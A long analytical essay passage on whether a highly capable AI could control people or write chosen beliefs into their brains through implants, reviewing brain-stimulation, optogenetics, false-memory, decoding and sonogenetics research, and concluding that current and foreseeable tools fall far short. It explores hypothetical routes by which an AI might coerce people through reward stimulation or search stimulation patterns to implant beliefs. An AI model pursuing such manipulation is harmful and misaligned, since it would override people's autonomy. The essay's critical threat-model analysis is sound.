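Brain stimulation can cause sudden and severe changes in mood. In *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (1999), Bejjani, Damier and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. When her doctors switched on one contact to treat her movement problems, she unexpectedly began to cry within seconds and said she no longer wanted to live. Her despair lifted less than 90 seconds after they switched the contact off. While the current was on, she sincerely thought her life was worthless, so stimulation can change what a person believes by changing their mood.

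Stimulation can also make people manic. The Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported in 2004 on a 62-year-old man who ran up serious debts while manic under stimulation. Without stimulation he was sane but so disabled that he needed nursing care. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off and his judgment was sound, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Temel, Kessels and colleagues (2006), in *Behavioural changes after bilateral subthalamic stimulation in advanced Parkinson disease*, reviewed results from 1,398 patients and found depression in 8% and mania or its milder form in 4%.

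Gambling is harder to attribute to the electrodes, which may start the habit in some patients with Parkinson's disease and help end it in others. The usual target, the subthalamic nucleus, seems to restrain hasty choices. In *Hold Your Horses* (2007), Frank, Samanta and colleagues found that patients with the stimulator on failed to slow down when two options were nearly equal. A few patients have begun gambling after the operation. But drugs that mimic dopamine, which most people with Parkinson's take, also cause compulsive gambling, and the operation lets doctors cut the dose. In *Subthalamic stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2012), Lhommée, Klinger and colleagues followed 63 patients whose doctors cut the dose after surgery, and found that gambling and similar compulsions faded.

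In 2014, Mantione, Figee and Denys described a Dutch man with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose taste in music changed after surgeons implanted a brain stimulator. He had never cared much for Johnny Cash, but some months after the surgery he wanted to hear almost nothing else. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old records. His doctors had not intended to change his taste, and would not know how to make another patient prefer a particular musician.

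Researchers dispute whether these effects amount to a change of personality. For *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients, about two thirds of whom said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after the operation. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued that ethicists had built a large literature on a handful of cases, without good measurements from before and after surgery. The disease, the change in drugs and the shock of suddenly being well could all make people feel unlike themselves. The dispute matters less for the question of control, because even the worst cases are accidents that doctors try to undo, and nobody has shown that a doctor could choose a new personality and install it.

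### The bull, the monkeys and the rats

Delgado never published a full scientific paper on his bulls. *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado´s Radio Controlled Bulls* (Marzullo, 2017) translates an account Delgado wrote in 1981 for a Spanish encyclopedia of bullfighting. Marzullo dates the experiments to 1964, a year later than most accounts. Each bull had between 14 and 28 electrodes, placed from the motor cortex down to the caudate nucleus and the thalamus, which help plan movement and relay signals for it. Delgado described two bulls in detail but did not record how many he used in total.

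A current of 0.5 mA on the left side of the brain made a bull named Cayetano turn his head left, and 0.7 mA made him spin in a full circle. The same current on the right turned him the other way, so Delgado could predict the direction. When Delgado pressed the button as Lucero, the famous bull, was charging, Lucero stopped abruptly two or three meters away and stood breathing and blinking. When the current ended, he charged again, furiously, and rammed the barrier that Delgado had stepped behind. On one occasion the transmitter failed and the bull reached Delgado, which gave him, he wrote, "a good scare".

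Delgado believed he had switched off aggression, but Marzullo points out that the caudate and thalamus are part of the movement system, and that a man whose punch freezes in mid-air may be as angry as before. The immediate second charge is consistent with stimulation blocking movement rather than aggression. So is an experiment on four cats, in which stimulating the caudate interfered with the directed movements of an attack but left the bodily signs of rage unchanged. In Delgado's favor, repeated stimulation made some bulls tolerate people in the ring for several minutes. But when he tried to make docile bulls aggressive, he produced body movements but no aggression. INHN's *A Distinguished but Controversial Career* describes the effects he obtained over his career as imprecise and poorly replicated.

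Bullfighting fans worried that cheats would use brain stimulation in the ring. Delgado answered that the equipment on the bull's head was impossible to hide, and that the effect varied from bull to bull.

In Delgado's other animals, the effects of stimulation depended heavily on the situation. *Brain Mechanisms for Offense, Defense, and Submission* reports that the same stimulation made monkeys aggressive or submissive depending on the rank of the other monkey present. A gibbon that attacked others when Delgado's team stimulated it in a laboratory colony ran off into the bushes when they stimulated it in the wild. To start a fight, an operator would have had to control which animals were present and where they were, as well as the stimulation.

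Steering worked better with the guided rats. In *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (2002), Talwar, Xu, John Chapin and colleagues put electrodes into five rats. Two electrodes stimulated the areas that sense the left and right whiskers, and a third stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway involved in reward. A pulse to a whisker area felt to the rat like a touch on those whiskers. If the rat turned toward that side, the operator stimulated the reward pathway. Once the rats were trained, the team could guide them from up to 500 meters away, through pipes, up trees and across brightly lit open spaces that rats normally avoid.

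This comes close to what people mean by remote control, since the operator chose the route and the rats followed it. But the current gave the rats a signal and a reward rather than moving their legs, and they had learned what the signal meant, as a dog learns to heel. They also did their own balancing and climbing. An operator could not have sent them anywhere they were unable to go by themselves, or used the method on an untrained rat.

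### Light and magnetism in gene-modified mice

Electric current excites whatever neurons are nearby, but optogenetics can target one type. Scientists use a virus to carry a gene, originally from algae, into neurons of that type. The neurons then make a protein that opens a channel in the cell's membrane when blue light falls on it. A thin optical fiber brings in the light, which makes only the neurons with the gene fire.

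Stimulating neurons with light has produced much stronger results in mice than anything seen in human patients. Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011), in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, used light to activate hunger neurons in the hypothalamus, a small brain region that regulates basic drives. With only 800 of these neurons active, mice began to eat voraciously within minutes. Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011), in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, made male mice attack other males, females and even an inflated glove. Electrical stimulation in the same place did not produce attacks, so the crudeness in this case came from the tool, and using light reduced it.

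Researchers have also controlled choices in mice. In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) trained mice to lick for water when they saw a particular striped pattern, and recorded which neurons in each animal's visual cortex responded to it. Later, with no pattern on the screen, they activated two well-chosen neurons, which set off the rest of the group, and the mice could respond as if they had seen the pattern. The method relied, though, on the mice's earlier training and on having already identified the relevant neurons in each animal.

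More recent methods need less hardware in the brain. In *In vivo magnetogenetics for cell-specific targeting and modulation of brain circuits* (2024), Choi, Shin and colleagues gave chosen neurons tiny magnetic particles. A rotating magnetic field twists the particles, which then pull on a pressure-sensitive channel. Depending on which neurons the researchers targeted, mice ate about twice or half as much, and females that had never given birth began gathering pups. Markus Meister had calculated in 2016 that earlier magnetic methods, which relied on an iron-storing protein, should have been too weak by a factor of at least 100,000. The larger manufactured particles avoid this problem. Wu, Yang and colleagues went back to using light in *Patterned wireless transcranial optogenetics generates artificial perception* (2025). They placed an array of small lights under the scalp to shine through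 the skull onto the cortex, and mice learned to use different patterns of light as cues for finding a reward.

The magnetic work fits the first premise, even though no wire enters the head. The neurons need both a new gene and the particles before the field can affect them, so an unmodified animal in the same field would feel nothing. To use this method on a person, someone would have to inject the target's brain first.

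### From movements and moods to plans

On the five tests, the cases compare as follows.

| Effect | Specific? | Reliable? | Overrides resistance? | Lasting? | Hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relived scenes (Penfield's patients) | No, the surgeon cannot choose the scene | No, a small minority | Untested | Ends with the current | No |
| Urge to move (7 patients in the study) | One body part | Unclear, few patients | No movement followed | Not shown | Partly, feels like a desire |
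| Movement without awareness (same study) | A simple movement | Unclear, few patients | Probably | Not shown | Yes |
| "Will to persevere" (2 patients) | A feeling with no goal | Yes, in both men | Untested | Not shown | No, they knew of the test |
| Mania under deep brain stimulation | No | No, about 4% | Often | While stimulation continues | Often, patients may not see it |
| Bull stopping in mid-charge | Stopping only | Varied by bull | Yes | No | No |
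| Guided rats (5) | Yes, a route | Yes, after training | Largely | No | Unknown |
| Hunger or attack in mice | One drive | Fairly | Often | Mostly ends with the light | Unknown |

Several effects are forceful, and some feel like the person's own doing, so the second premise would be false if "crude" meant weak. But none of these experiments has installed a chosen belief or plan in a person. The current triggers movements, flashes of light, urges or moods that the brain can already produce, whereas a plan to visit a certain bank on Tuesday and lie to the clerk depends on what that person knows about the bank and the clerk. Experiments that gave mice a false memory came somewhat closer to installing a belief, but they reused a memory the mice had already formed.

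### Whether control of reward would be enough

A controller might not need to change anyone's beliefs. If an AI could switch someone's pleasure or misery on and off, perhaps it could train them to do anything, the way Talwar's team trained the rats. There is good animal evidence for this. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that rats will cross an electrified grid for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle and press a lever for 24 hours or more, until they collapse. It also repeats an unpublished story about a macaque that would not let go of the device that triggered the current. The experimenter could not pull it away, and a mechanic solved the problem with a motor built for retracting an airplane's landing gear.

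In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to treat chronic pain and found that stimulation gave her erotic pleasure. She used it all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Anyone else who controlled the dial would have had great power over her, much as a dealer has over an addict.

Still, her compulsion was to turn the dial, not to do anything else an operator might have wanted. In *Deep Brain Stimulation to Reward Circuitry Alleviates Anhedonia in Refractory Major Depression*, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2008) saw a similar limit when they stimulated a reward area in three people with severe depression. One patient decided to visit Cologne's cathedral, and another wanted to take up bowling again. The current seems to have restored their motivation, and the patients decided what to do with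 it.

*Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* recounts how the psychiatrist Robert Heath tried to change a gay man's sexuality by stimulating his reward system during sex with a woman. He declared it a success, but by Heath's own account the man also had sex with men afterward. The experiment was an abuse of a patient. It also can't show that the stimulation changed whom the man desired, because it involved only one patient, who was under pressure, and had no comparison.

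To get someone to do a particular thing, an operator would have to link the reward to that act. A rat can be trained to turn left because it turns often anyway, and the operator can reward the left turns. People don't transfer money to strangers by chance often enough for this to work, so the operator would have to tell the person what to do. The person would then know about the bargain and could report it, ask a surgeon to remove the device or refuse, though refusing might be very hard. An intruder could similarly extort money from a Parkinson's patient by switching off the stimulator and promising to turn it back on once the patient paid.

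## Why no device can write a chosen belief

An operator with a device that could write beliefs into the brain would not need rewards or threats. For example, a bank clerk who believed that a visitor owned the contents of the vault would open it for him. The third premise is that nobody can build such a device, because it would have to reach the right neurons and the operator would have to know what to make them do. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other.

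### Electrodes and neurons

Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 electrodes, or one for every 86 million neurons in the brain. A fairer comparison counts only the neurons in the area where the electrodes are. Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex in the primary visual cortex, which has roughly 140 million neurons on each side of the brain. If a surgeon put all 1,000 electrodes in the primary visual cortex on one side, there would be one for every 140,000 neurons there.

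An electrode does not control even the small group of cells around its tip. In 2009 Mark Histed, Vincent Bonin and Clay Reid tracked which neurons an electrode excited in mice and cats, using a microscope and a dye that brightens when a neuron fires. A weak current excited a sparse scattering of neurons, some of them millimeters away, while many cells close to the tip stayed silent. Current acts most easily on axons, the long fibers that carry a neuron's pulses to other cells, and an axon running past the tip may belong to a distant neuron. When the researchers moved the tip by a few hundredths of a millimeter, the current excited a largely different set of cells.

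The excited neurons then affect others. In *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023) sent single pulses through one electrode at a time in three macaques. Neurons all over the electrode array fired, with delays of up to 12 milliseconds, and then often fell quiet for up to 150 milliseconds. More current made the neurons more likely to fire but also lengthened the quiet period. In *Spatio-temporal characteristics of population responses evoked by microstimulation in the barrel cortex*, Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin (2018) found that one pulse activated several millimeters of cortex in rats. An engineer therefore has no setting that will reliably excite one neuron without affecting its neighbor.

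Adding electrodes would help up to a point, but they take up room. If every neuron in the brain had its own wire, a hundredth of a millimeter thick and 1.5 mm long (the length of the electrodes in several speech implants), the wires would fill about 10 liters. A brain has a volume of about 1.3 liters. Even if each wire had 16 contacts, so that fewer wires were needed, the wires would take up half as much space as the brain. According to Kozai, a device that could imitate all the senses would need millions of electrodes in every sensory region, and most of the brain would have to be damaged, removed or pushed out of the skull to make room.

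Inserting each wire also injures tissue, and scar tissue can form around the wire and separate it from the neurons. Soft wires do less harm but can move. The French technology site Clubic reports that a few weeks after Noland Arbaugh's operation, some of the threads that carry his electrodes had pulled back out of his brain, and Neuralink had to change its software to restore his control of the cursor. Engineers are making progress on these problems. Rice University's *Flexible nanoelectrodes can provide fine-grained brain stimulation* describes very thin, flexible electrodes that need less current, excite neurons more selectively and stay stable for longer.

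### Artificial touch

Touch and sight are good tests of how well anyone can write to the brain, because neuroscientists have detailed maps of both.

Researchers have been producing artificial touch for years by stimulating the brain. *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans* covers five people with spinal cord injuries who had electrodes in the brain area that processes touch from the hand for two to ten years. The neuroscientist Charles Greenspon told UChicago Medicine in *Fine-tuned brain-computer interface makes prosthetic limbs feel more real* that for about a decade the result was mostly an on/off signal, often so weak that patients struggled to tell where on the hand they felt it. His team has since worked on making the sensations stronger, more stable and easier to locate.

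The sensations still don't feel natural. According to Kozai, a patient may feel buzzing from one electrode, tapping from the next and cooling from a third. Turning up the current makes the feeling stronger but not more lifelike. Researchers can choose which finger the patient feels it in, but they can find out what it feels like only by asking. *Neural mechanisms underlying intracortical microstimulation for sensory restoration* (Hughes, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review that Kozai co-wrote, concludes that scientists do not yet understand well how this kind of stimulation activates neurons or what that means for perception.

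A crude signal can still be useful. *Advanced neuroprosthetic electrode design optimized by electromagnetic finite element simulation* mentions a 2021 experiment that used such signals as live feedback for a robot arm controlled by thought. Once the user has learned what a buzz means, they can use it to know when the robot's hand has touched something.

### Artificial sight

Stimulating the visual cortex makes a person see small spots of light called phosphenes. Engineers often hope to use these like pixels on a screen, with more electrodes giving a sharper picture. Kozai says this has not worked because the spots do not combine into a face or any other picture.

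Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, explain why. Each neuron in the primary visual cortex responds to light in one small region of the visual field, called its receptive field, and usually to a particular pattern there, such as an edge at a certain angle. The receptive fields of different neurons overlap. In Fine and Boynton's model, a person whose neurons are stimulated artificially sees the sum of those fields:

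P(x, y) = Σ sᵢ · Rᵢ(x, y)

P is the brightness at each point of the visual field, Rᵢ is the receptive field of neuron i, and sᵢ is how strongly the current excites that neuron. Each R is a smudge, so adding many of them gives a blurred picture. Fine and Boynton simulated 45,000 electrodes that each excited a single neuron, which is far better than any real implant, and used them to show a film of a cat. The cat is sharp on a screen with 45,000 pixels but blurry and barely recognizable through the simulated implant, according to the University of Washington's *UW model shows cortical implants like Elon Musk’s Blindsight unlikely to exceed* (2024).

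Finer electrodes would not solve this. In the simulations, shrinking the patch of stimulated tissue below half a millimeter in radius brought little benefit. Of three electrode layouts, the one with the fewest electrodes gave the clearest picture because its blurred spots were farther apart. Natural vision is sharp because the brain interprets a pattern of activity across many neurons. Seeing even one star in a dark sky involves hundreds or thousands of neurons, each responding by the right amount.

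To reproduce that pattern, an engineer would have to know what each neuron contributes. Fine pointed out that nobody can stimulate 44,000 cells in a blind person and ask for a drawing each time, because it would take years. Even at one minute per drawing, it would take 733 hours, or two hours a day for a year. She added that people might learn to make better use of a wrong code, but that there is no evidence they can adapt to one on a large scale.

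This simulation is simple and covers only one visual area, but it predicts the brightness and size of the phosphenes that patients have reported, with correlations of around 0.8. It also fits an odd result from 2020, when Michael Beauchamp and colleagues found that patients could not read a letter formed by switching on several electrodes together, but could read one traced by switching them on one after another. *Brain-Machine Interfaces to Assist the Blind* reports that monkeys with 1,024 electrodes in their visual areas recognized simple shapes, motion and letters. So electrodes can write a readable symbol into the visual cortex, but a person could disbelieve a sentence written this way, just as they could disbelieve a voice made of microwave clicks.

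Neuralink's Blindsight, an implant for blind people, would work on the same principle. A camera in a pair of glasses sends images to electrodes in the visual cortex. NDTV reported that in June 2025 Neuralink engineer Joseph O'Doherty said a monkey with the implant had moved its eyes toward a spot the implant was meant to make it see at least two thirds of the time. The visual cortex will be harder to reach in people because more of it lies deep in a fold of the brain.

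As of December 3, 2026, Neuralink had not reported implanting Blindsight in anyone. In March 2025, Elon Musk said the first operation would happen by the end of that year. On December 3, 2026, he wrote that it was coming "soon", without naming a date or a patient, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026). He has compared what the first users will see to Atari graphics. Neuralink's other implant, Telepathy, only records. Arbaugh has one, and its trials had 21 participants at the end of January 2026.

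MeteoWeb's *Vedere senza occhi* (2026) accurately describes Blindsight as Neuralink's move from reading the brain to writing to it, but the images the company hopes to make users see are spots and outlines. A much better version might one day show a user a realistic scene that was not there, deceiving her as a faked video could.

### Why computers read the brain better than they write to it

Reading has advanced much faster, and some of the results are startling. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023), volunteers lay in an MRI scanner and listened to stories for 16 hours each. The scanner tracks blood flow, which changes so slowly that a single image blends the effects of 20 words or more. The team therefore could not simply look up each word. They trained a model for each volunteer that predicted how that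 person's brain would respond to any given text, and then ran it backward, as *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (2024) explains, using Bayes' law:

P(text | scan) ∝ P(scan | text) × P(text)

A language model supplies the last term by proposing likely next words. The volunteer's own model then predicts the scan each proposal would cause, and the computer keeps the proposals whose predicted scans best match the real one.

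The output captures the gist more often than the words. When a narrator said she had not known whether to scream, cry or run away, the decoder's output described her screaming and crying. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the original, was 92 to 94%. Andy Matuschak calls this figure misleading in his notes on the paper, since the decoder is meant to recover meaning. The method also needed the volunteers' cooperation. They could defeat it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story, and a decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance.

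Recordings from sensors outside the head may become more useful as data accumulates. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) decoded words from the electrical and magnetic brain signals of 723 people who were reading or listening. Accuracy kept rising with the amount of data.

Implants do far better. Casey Harrell, who has the paralyzing disease ALS and whose speech is very hard to understand, received 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex in 2023. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports that after half an hour of training data, the system decoded his words with 99.6% accuracy from a vocabulary of 50 words. After another 1.4 hours, it reached 90.2% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues,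 2026) reports that accuracy in tests had risen to 99.2% by 2026. Harrell has used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and rated 92% of his everyday sentences as at least mostly correct, according to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026).

In November 2026 the same university announced results from a system that turns brain signals directly into a voice, with a delay of 10 milliseconds. Johnson reports in *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* that listeners could make out 94% of the words after the team reanalyzed its data. A trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS used an implant to sing a scale. Outside experts still wanted to see real-time tests.

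All these patients were trying to speak. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) showed that an implant can also pick up words people only say in their heads, because silent speech produces a weaker version of the brain activity seen in attempted speech. The decoder got 14 to 33% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26 to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

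| System | Training per person | Result | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI decoder (Tang and colleagues) | 16 hours | Gist; 92–94% word error rate | Lie in a scanner and follow a story |
| Silent speech implant (Kunz and colleagues) | Up to 1 hour, plus earlier recordings of attempted speech | 26–54% word error rate | Say a given sentence silently |
| Speech implant (Card and colleagues) | About 2 hours to reach 90%, then constant adjustment | 99.2% of words correct | Try to speak |

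Kunz and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could pick up private thoughts. When they asked participants to think about something like a favorite movie quote, it produced mostly gibberish. It did better when participants silently counted colored shapes on a screen. The numbers it produced tended to rise as the counting went on, so it was picking up something nobody had asked the participants to say, even silently. The team also built a lock that keeps the decoder off until the user thinks of a keyword, and the lock was right 98.75% of the time.

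These successes in reading the brain don't carry over to writing to it. A pollster who interviews 1,000 people can predict a national election fairly well, but changing those 1,000 people's votes would almost never change the result. A decoder similarly relies on a small sample of neurons whose activity is correlated with activity in the rest of the brain. A language model that predicts likely words and a user who corrects mistakes also help it. Someone writing to the brain would have none of this help, and would have to produce the wider activity that the sample only partly reflects.

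Another problem is that the best decoders record from areas that control speech movements. Harrell's implant correctly decoded the sentence "can you turn on the air conditioning i am getting hot". His electrodes are in the area that moves the mouth, so they recorded his attempt to say the words, not the feeling of being hot. Even if someone could replay the same activity perfectly through those electrodes, the most we could expect is that Harrell would try to say the sentence. He would not feel warmer or believe that he was.

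### What it would take to write a belief

Nobody knows where in the brain a belief is, and it probably isn't in any one place. *The Engram's Dark Horse*, a review of memory research, notes that even when a memory first forms, it seems to involve neurons in several regions. Even perception is hard to locate in the brain. According to The Conversation, when someone sees a face, much of the resulting brain activity has to do with attention, memory or preparing to report what they saw, and neuroscientists have not separated this from the activity of simply seeing the face.

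Beliefs also depend on one another. In an essay from the 1970s, Dennett imagined a surgeon who wires into a man the belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When someone in a bar asks about his family, the man mentions the brother, but he has no answer when asked for the brother's name. He may well decide that he misspoke. To make the belief last, the surgeon would have to add a name, a face and a shared childhood, and remove the man's memories of growing up without a brother.

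This argument shows that writing a belief would take many changes, but it doesn't rule out writing an isolated one. In Capgras delusion, which can follow a brain injury, a person becomes convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. They keep believing this against all the evidence, even though their other beliefs stay largely intact. A damaged brain can therefore support a false belief that fits badly with the person's other beliefs. But nobody chose what the injury would make the person believe, and no doctor knows how to cause a delusion with chosen content.

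The pattern of brain activity that carried the belief would differ from person to person, as Buschman pointed out, and it might not keep working in the same person. Harrell's decoder has to recalibrate itself continually because the activity it records slowly shifts, and a pattern used to write a belief would presumably go out of date in the same way.

### False memories in mice

The best evidence that scientists can write something like a belief comes from mice. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues made mice fear a box where nothing bad had happened to them. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews this line of work.

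The researchers used mice whose neurons made a light-sensitive protein when active, unless a drug in the food blocked the process. They took the mice off the drug and let them explore a harmless box, A, so that the neurons active there became sensitive to light. These neurons were in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps tell one place from another. The researchers then put the mice back on the drug. The next day, they moved the mice to a different box, B, and shocked their feet while shining light into the brain to reactivate the neurons from A. When the mice later returned to A, they froze in fear, but they did not freeze in a third box that was new to them.

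This experiment does well on several of the five tests. The researchers chose which place the mice would fear, the fear outlasted the light, and nothing suggests the mice could tell it from an ordinary memory. The mice also expected a certain box to hurt them, which is about as close as a mouse can come to having a belief.

But the researchers didn't compose the memory. The mice had really been in box A, and their own brains had formed the representation of it. The shocks were real too. The light only made the neurons for A active during the shocks, and the mice's ordinary learning linked the two. The researchers could therefore connect the box to the pain without knowing how to write either experience into a brain. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* calls the result a "hybrid" memory, and says it is unclear whether such methods reproduce the content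 of natural recall. The choice of neurons also matters. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* notes that the method worked in the dentate gyrus but failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus.

*Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* mentions that something similar works in the olfactory bulb, which handles smell. In 2019, Gisella Vetere and colleagues stimulated the spot there that responds to one particular odor, together with brain pathways for reward or aversion. The mice then sought out or avoided the real odor, although they had never smelled it. Researchers can therefore write some memories from scratch. This was possible because smell has a simple code at that stage. Neurons with the same odor receptor connect to nearly the same place in every mouse, so the researchers knew in advance where to shine the light. The brain has no such inherited location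 for a concept like Cleveland.

### Searching by trial and error

An AI might not need to know the code. It could try a pattern of stimulation, see what happened, keep whatever worked and try again. Doctors already adjust deep brain stimulators in roughly this way, and Fine and Boynton say the whole field of neural implants relies on intuition and trial and error. An AI could test settings faster than a doctor and keep track of far more of them.

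An implant can produce far too many patterns to test them all on a person. With 1,000 electrodes that can each only be on or off, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> patterns, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. A person who sat through one trial every ten seconds, 16 hours a day for 50 years, would complete about 105 million trials, enough to test every pattern on 26 electrodes. Each additional electrode would double the time needed. Real electrodes also vary in strength and timing, which makes the number of patterns far larger.

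This calculation rules out trying every pattern, but a good search doesn't need to. In the game of twenty questions, each answer can halve the number of possibilities. In the same way, 1,000 perfectly chosen yes-or-no trials could pick out one pattern among 2<sup>1000</sup>, and at ten seconds each they would take less than three hours. The number of patterns therefore matters less than whether the AI can tell after each trial if it is closer to the right one.

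Partial success gives useful feedback with phosphenes, because a patient can point to where the light appeared. With a belief, a pattern that was 5% right would probably produce no belief at all, or a tingle. In the Stanford map of the cortex, patients noticed nothing at about four in five sites in the network for memory and self-reflection, and an AI searching for the right pattern couldn't learn much from repeated stimulation that had no noticeable effect. The AI would also need some way to measure the belief. No decoder can do that, so it would have to ask, and a person who didn't want to be controlled could lie. Repeated questions about a brother in Cleveland might make a man without one start to wonder whether he had one, but the questions would have caused that, not the electrodes.

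Also, if a belief depends on neurons in many regions and the electrodes are all in one, perhaps none of the 10<sup>301</sup> patterns produces it.

Neurons do not fire independently, which could shorten the search. Kunz and colleagues found that just three combined measures captured 62 to 86% of the variation in their recordings. If an AI could set three such measures, each to one of ten levels, it would have only 1,000 combinations to try. However, those recordings covered only seven words, each spoken or imagined, and a set that small does not need many measures. Covering everything a person might believe would surely take more, and nobody has identified them.

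Neurons can also be ordered by location. Where neurons with the same preference sit close together, stimulation through one electrode can bias a judgment. *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons* describes how stimulation at such sites shifts what monkeys report seeing. In its own experiment on surface gloss, however, the sites where stimulation changed the monkeys' choices did not quite match those where the researchers had found gloss-sensitive neurons.

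An AI could also do much of the searching without the patient. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* presents software that simulates artificial vision so that a computer can optimize the stimulation, and Fine and Boynton suggest using their virtual patients for the same purpose. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* tests whether recordings of a resting monkey's brain can predict what a pulse will do there. Accurate predictions would greatly reduce the number of trials needed. The prefrontal cortex is involved in planning and decisions, so this work is closer to what a controller would want. Brains are also similar enough that a decoder needs less training on each new person. In 2025 Tang and his colleague Alexander Huth adapted their decoder to new people with about an hour of scanning each, by matching each person's brain responses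 to those of the original volunteers.

These shortcuts mostly come from studies of sight and speech, where researchers can match each brain recording to the picture the monkey saw or the word the patient tried to say. To build a simulator of belief, an AI would need recordings from people whose beliefs were changing, labeled with what they believed at each moment, and no such collection exists.

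## Whether a far more capable AI could remove the barriers

Someone could start making those recordings now, and a very capable AI might need fewer of them than a human team. The fourth premise is that greater intelligence alone does not provide the tools and the neural code needed for direct control.

The strongest argument that a far more capable AI could remove the barriers begins with physics, since no physical law prevents beliefs from being controlled. The barriers are a lack of knowledge and equipment, and people get both through research, which AI already speeds up. Tools also improve in jumps, as happened with optogenetics, which controls neurons with light and relies on an algae gene that existed long before researchers used it. An AI that knew all of biology might find the next such tool years before people would.

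OpenAI has invested in a modest version of this idea. Its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says AI will speed up bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering at Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup it helped fund. This is a reasonable hope from an investor, but not a result.

### Possible routes into the brain

Implants with more electrodes are the most developed route. Swetlitz, Rai and Tong reported in a May 2026 explainer for Bloomberg that hundreds of people have received a BCI. More than 85 of them had Precision Neuroscience's film of electrodes, which lies on the brain without piercing it. Ten had Synchron's device, which doctors thread through the jugular vein to a blood vessel at the top of the brain. An AI could design better electrodes, but every wire that enters the brain would still take up room and injure tissue.

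Science Corporation's PRIMA chip, one of the best devices for writing signals into the nervous system, sits at the back of the eye rather than in the brain. It lets people with damaged retinas see shapes and even read, in black and white. It can work because the retina has a simple map, in which each spot receives light from one direction, and the rest of the visual system interprets the result as usual. Nobody has found a similar map for beliefs.

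Merge Labs wants to avoid putting wires into the brain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company, which launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the company plans to put proteins into neurons to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. One founder says ultrasound can distinguish details a tenth of a millimeter across. A cube of brain that size holds about 70 neurons, so ultrasound would show far more detail than today's scanners but still wouldn't distinguish individual neurons. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head.

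Merge has not said how it would get the proteins into the neurons. The likely method is gene therapy, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The company thinks of its work "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026).

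Weak ultrasound can also make chosen neurons fire if scientists first give them a gene for a pressure-sensitive channel, a method called sonogenetics. Hou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Mechanogenetics to Modulate Specific Deep Neural Circuits*, injected a virus carrying such a gene into the hypothalamus of mice. Three weeks later they injected tiny gas-filled bubbles, which amplify the ultrasound, and mounted a small ultrasound source on each mouse's head. When they switched it on, the mice stopped eating within about a second. Mice that had only the gene or only the bubbles ate normally.

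Each group had six mice, and the targeting was imperfect. About 25% of the modified neurons showed signs of recent activity, but so did 11% of the unmodified cells around them. The method also needed two injections into the brain, which Hou and colleagues call a barrier to using it in patients.

*Sonogenetics for precision medicine*, a 2026 review, describes similar successes in other rodents. Ultrasound halved seizure activity in rats, and mice with the added channel in their visual cortex responded to ultrasound as if it were a light. The review recommends trying the best-studied channels in monkeys next. *iSonogenetics for incisionless cell-type-specific neuromodulation of non-human primate brains* is a plan to do this without surgery. The Salk Institute (2026) has an award of up to $41.3 million over up to five and a half years to bring sonogenetics to clinical trials, starting with nerves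 outside the brain.

Even if sonogenetics worked perfectly in people, it would select neurons mainly by type. That is enough to affect hunger, because the same types of neuron regulate hunger in every mouse. But no type of neuron is specific to a particular belief, such as the belief that one has a brother in Cleveland.

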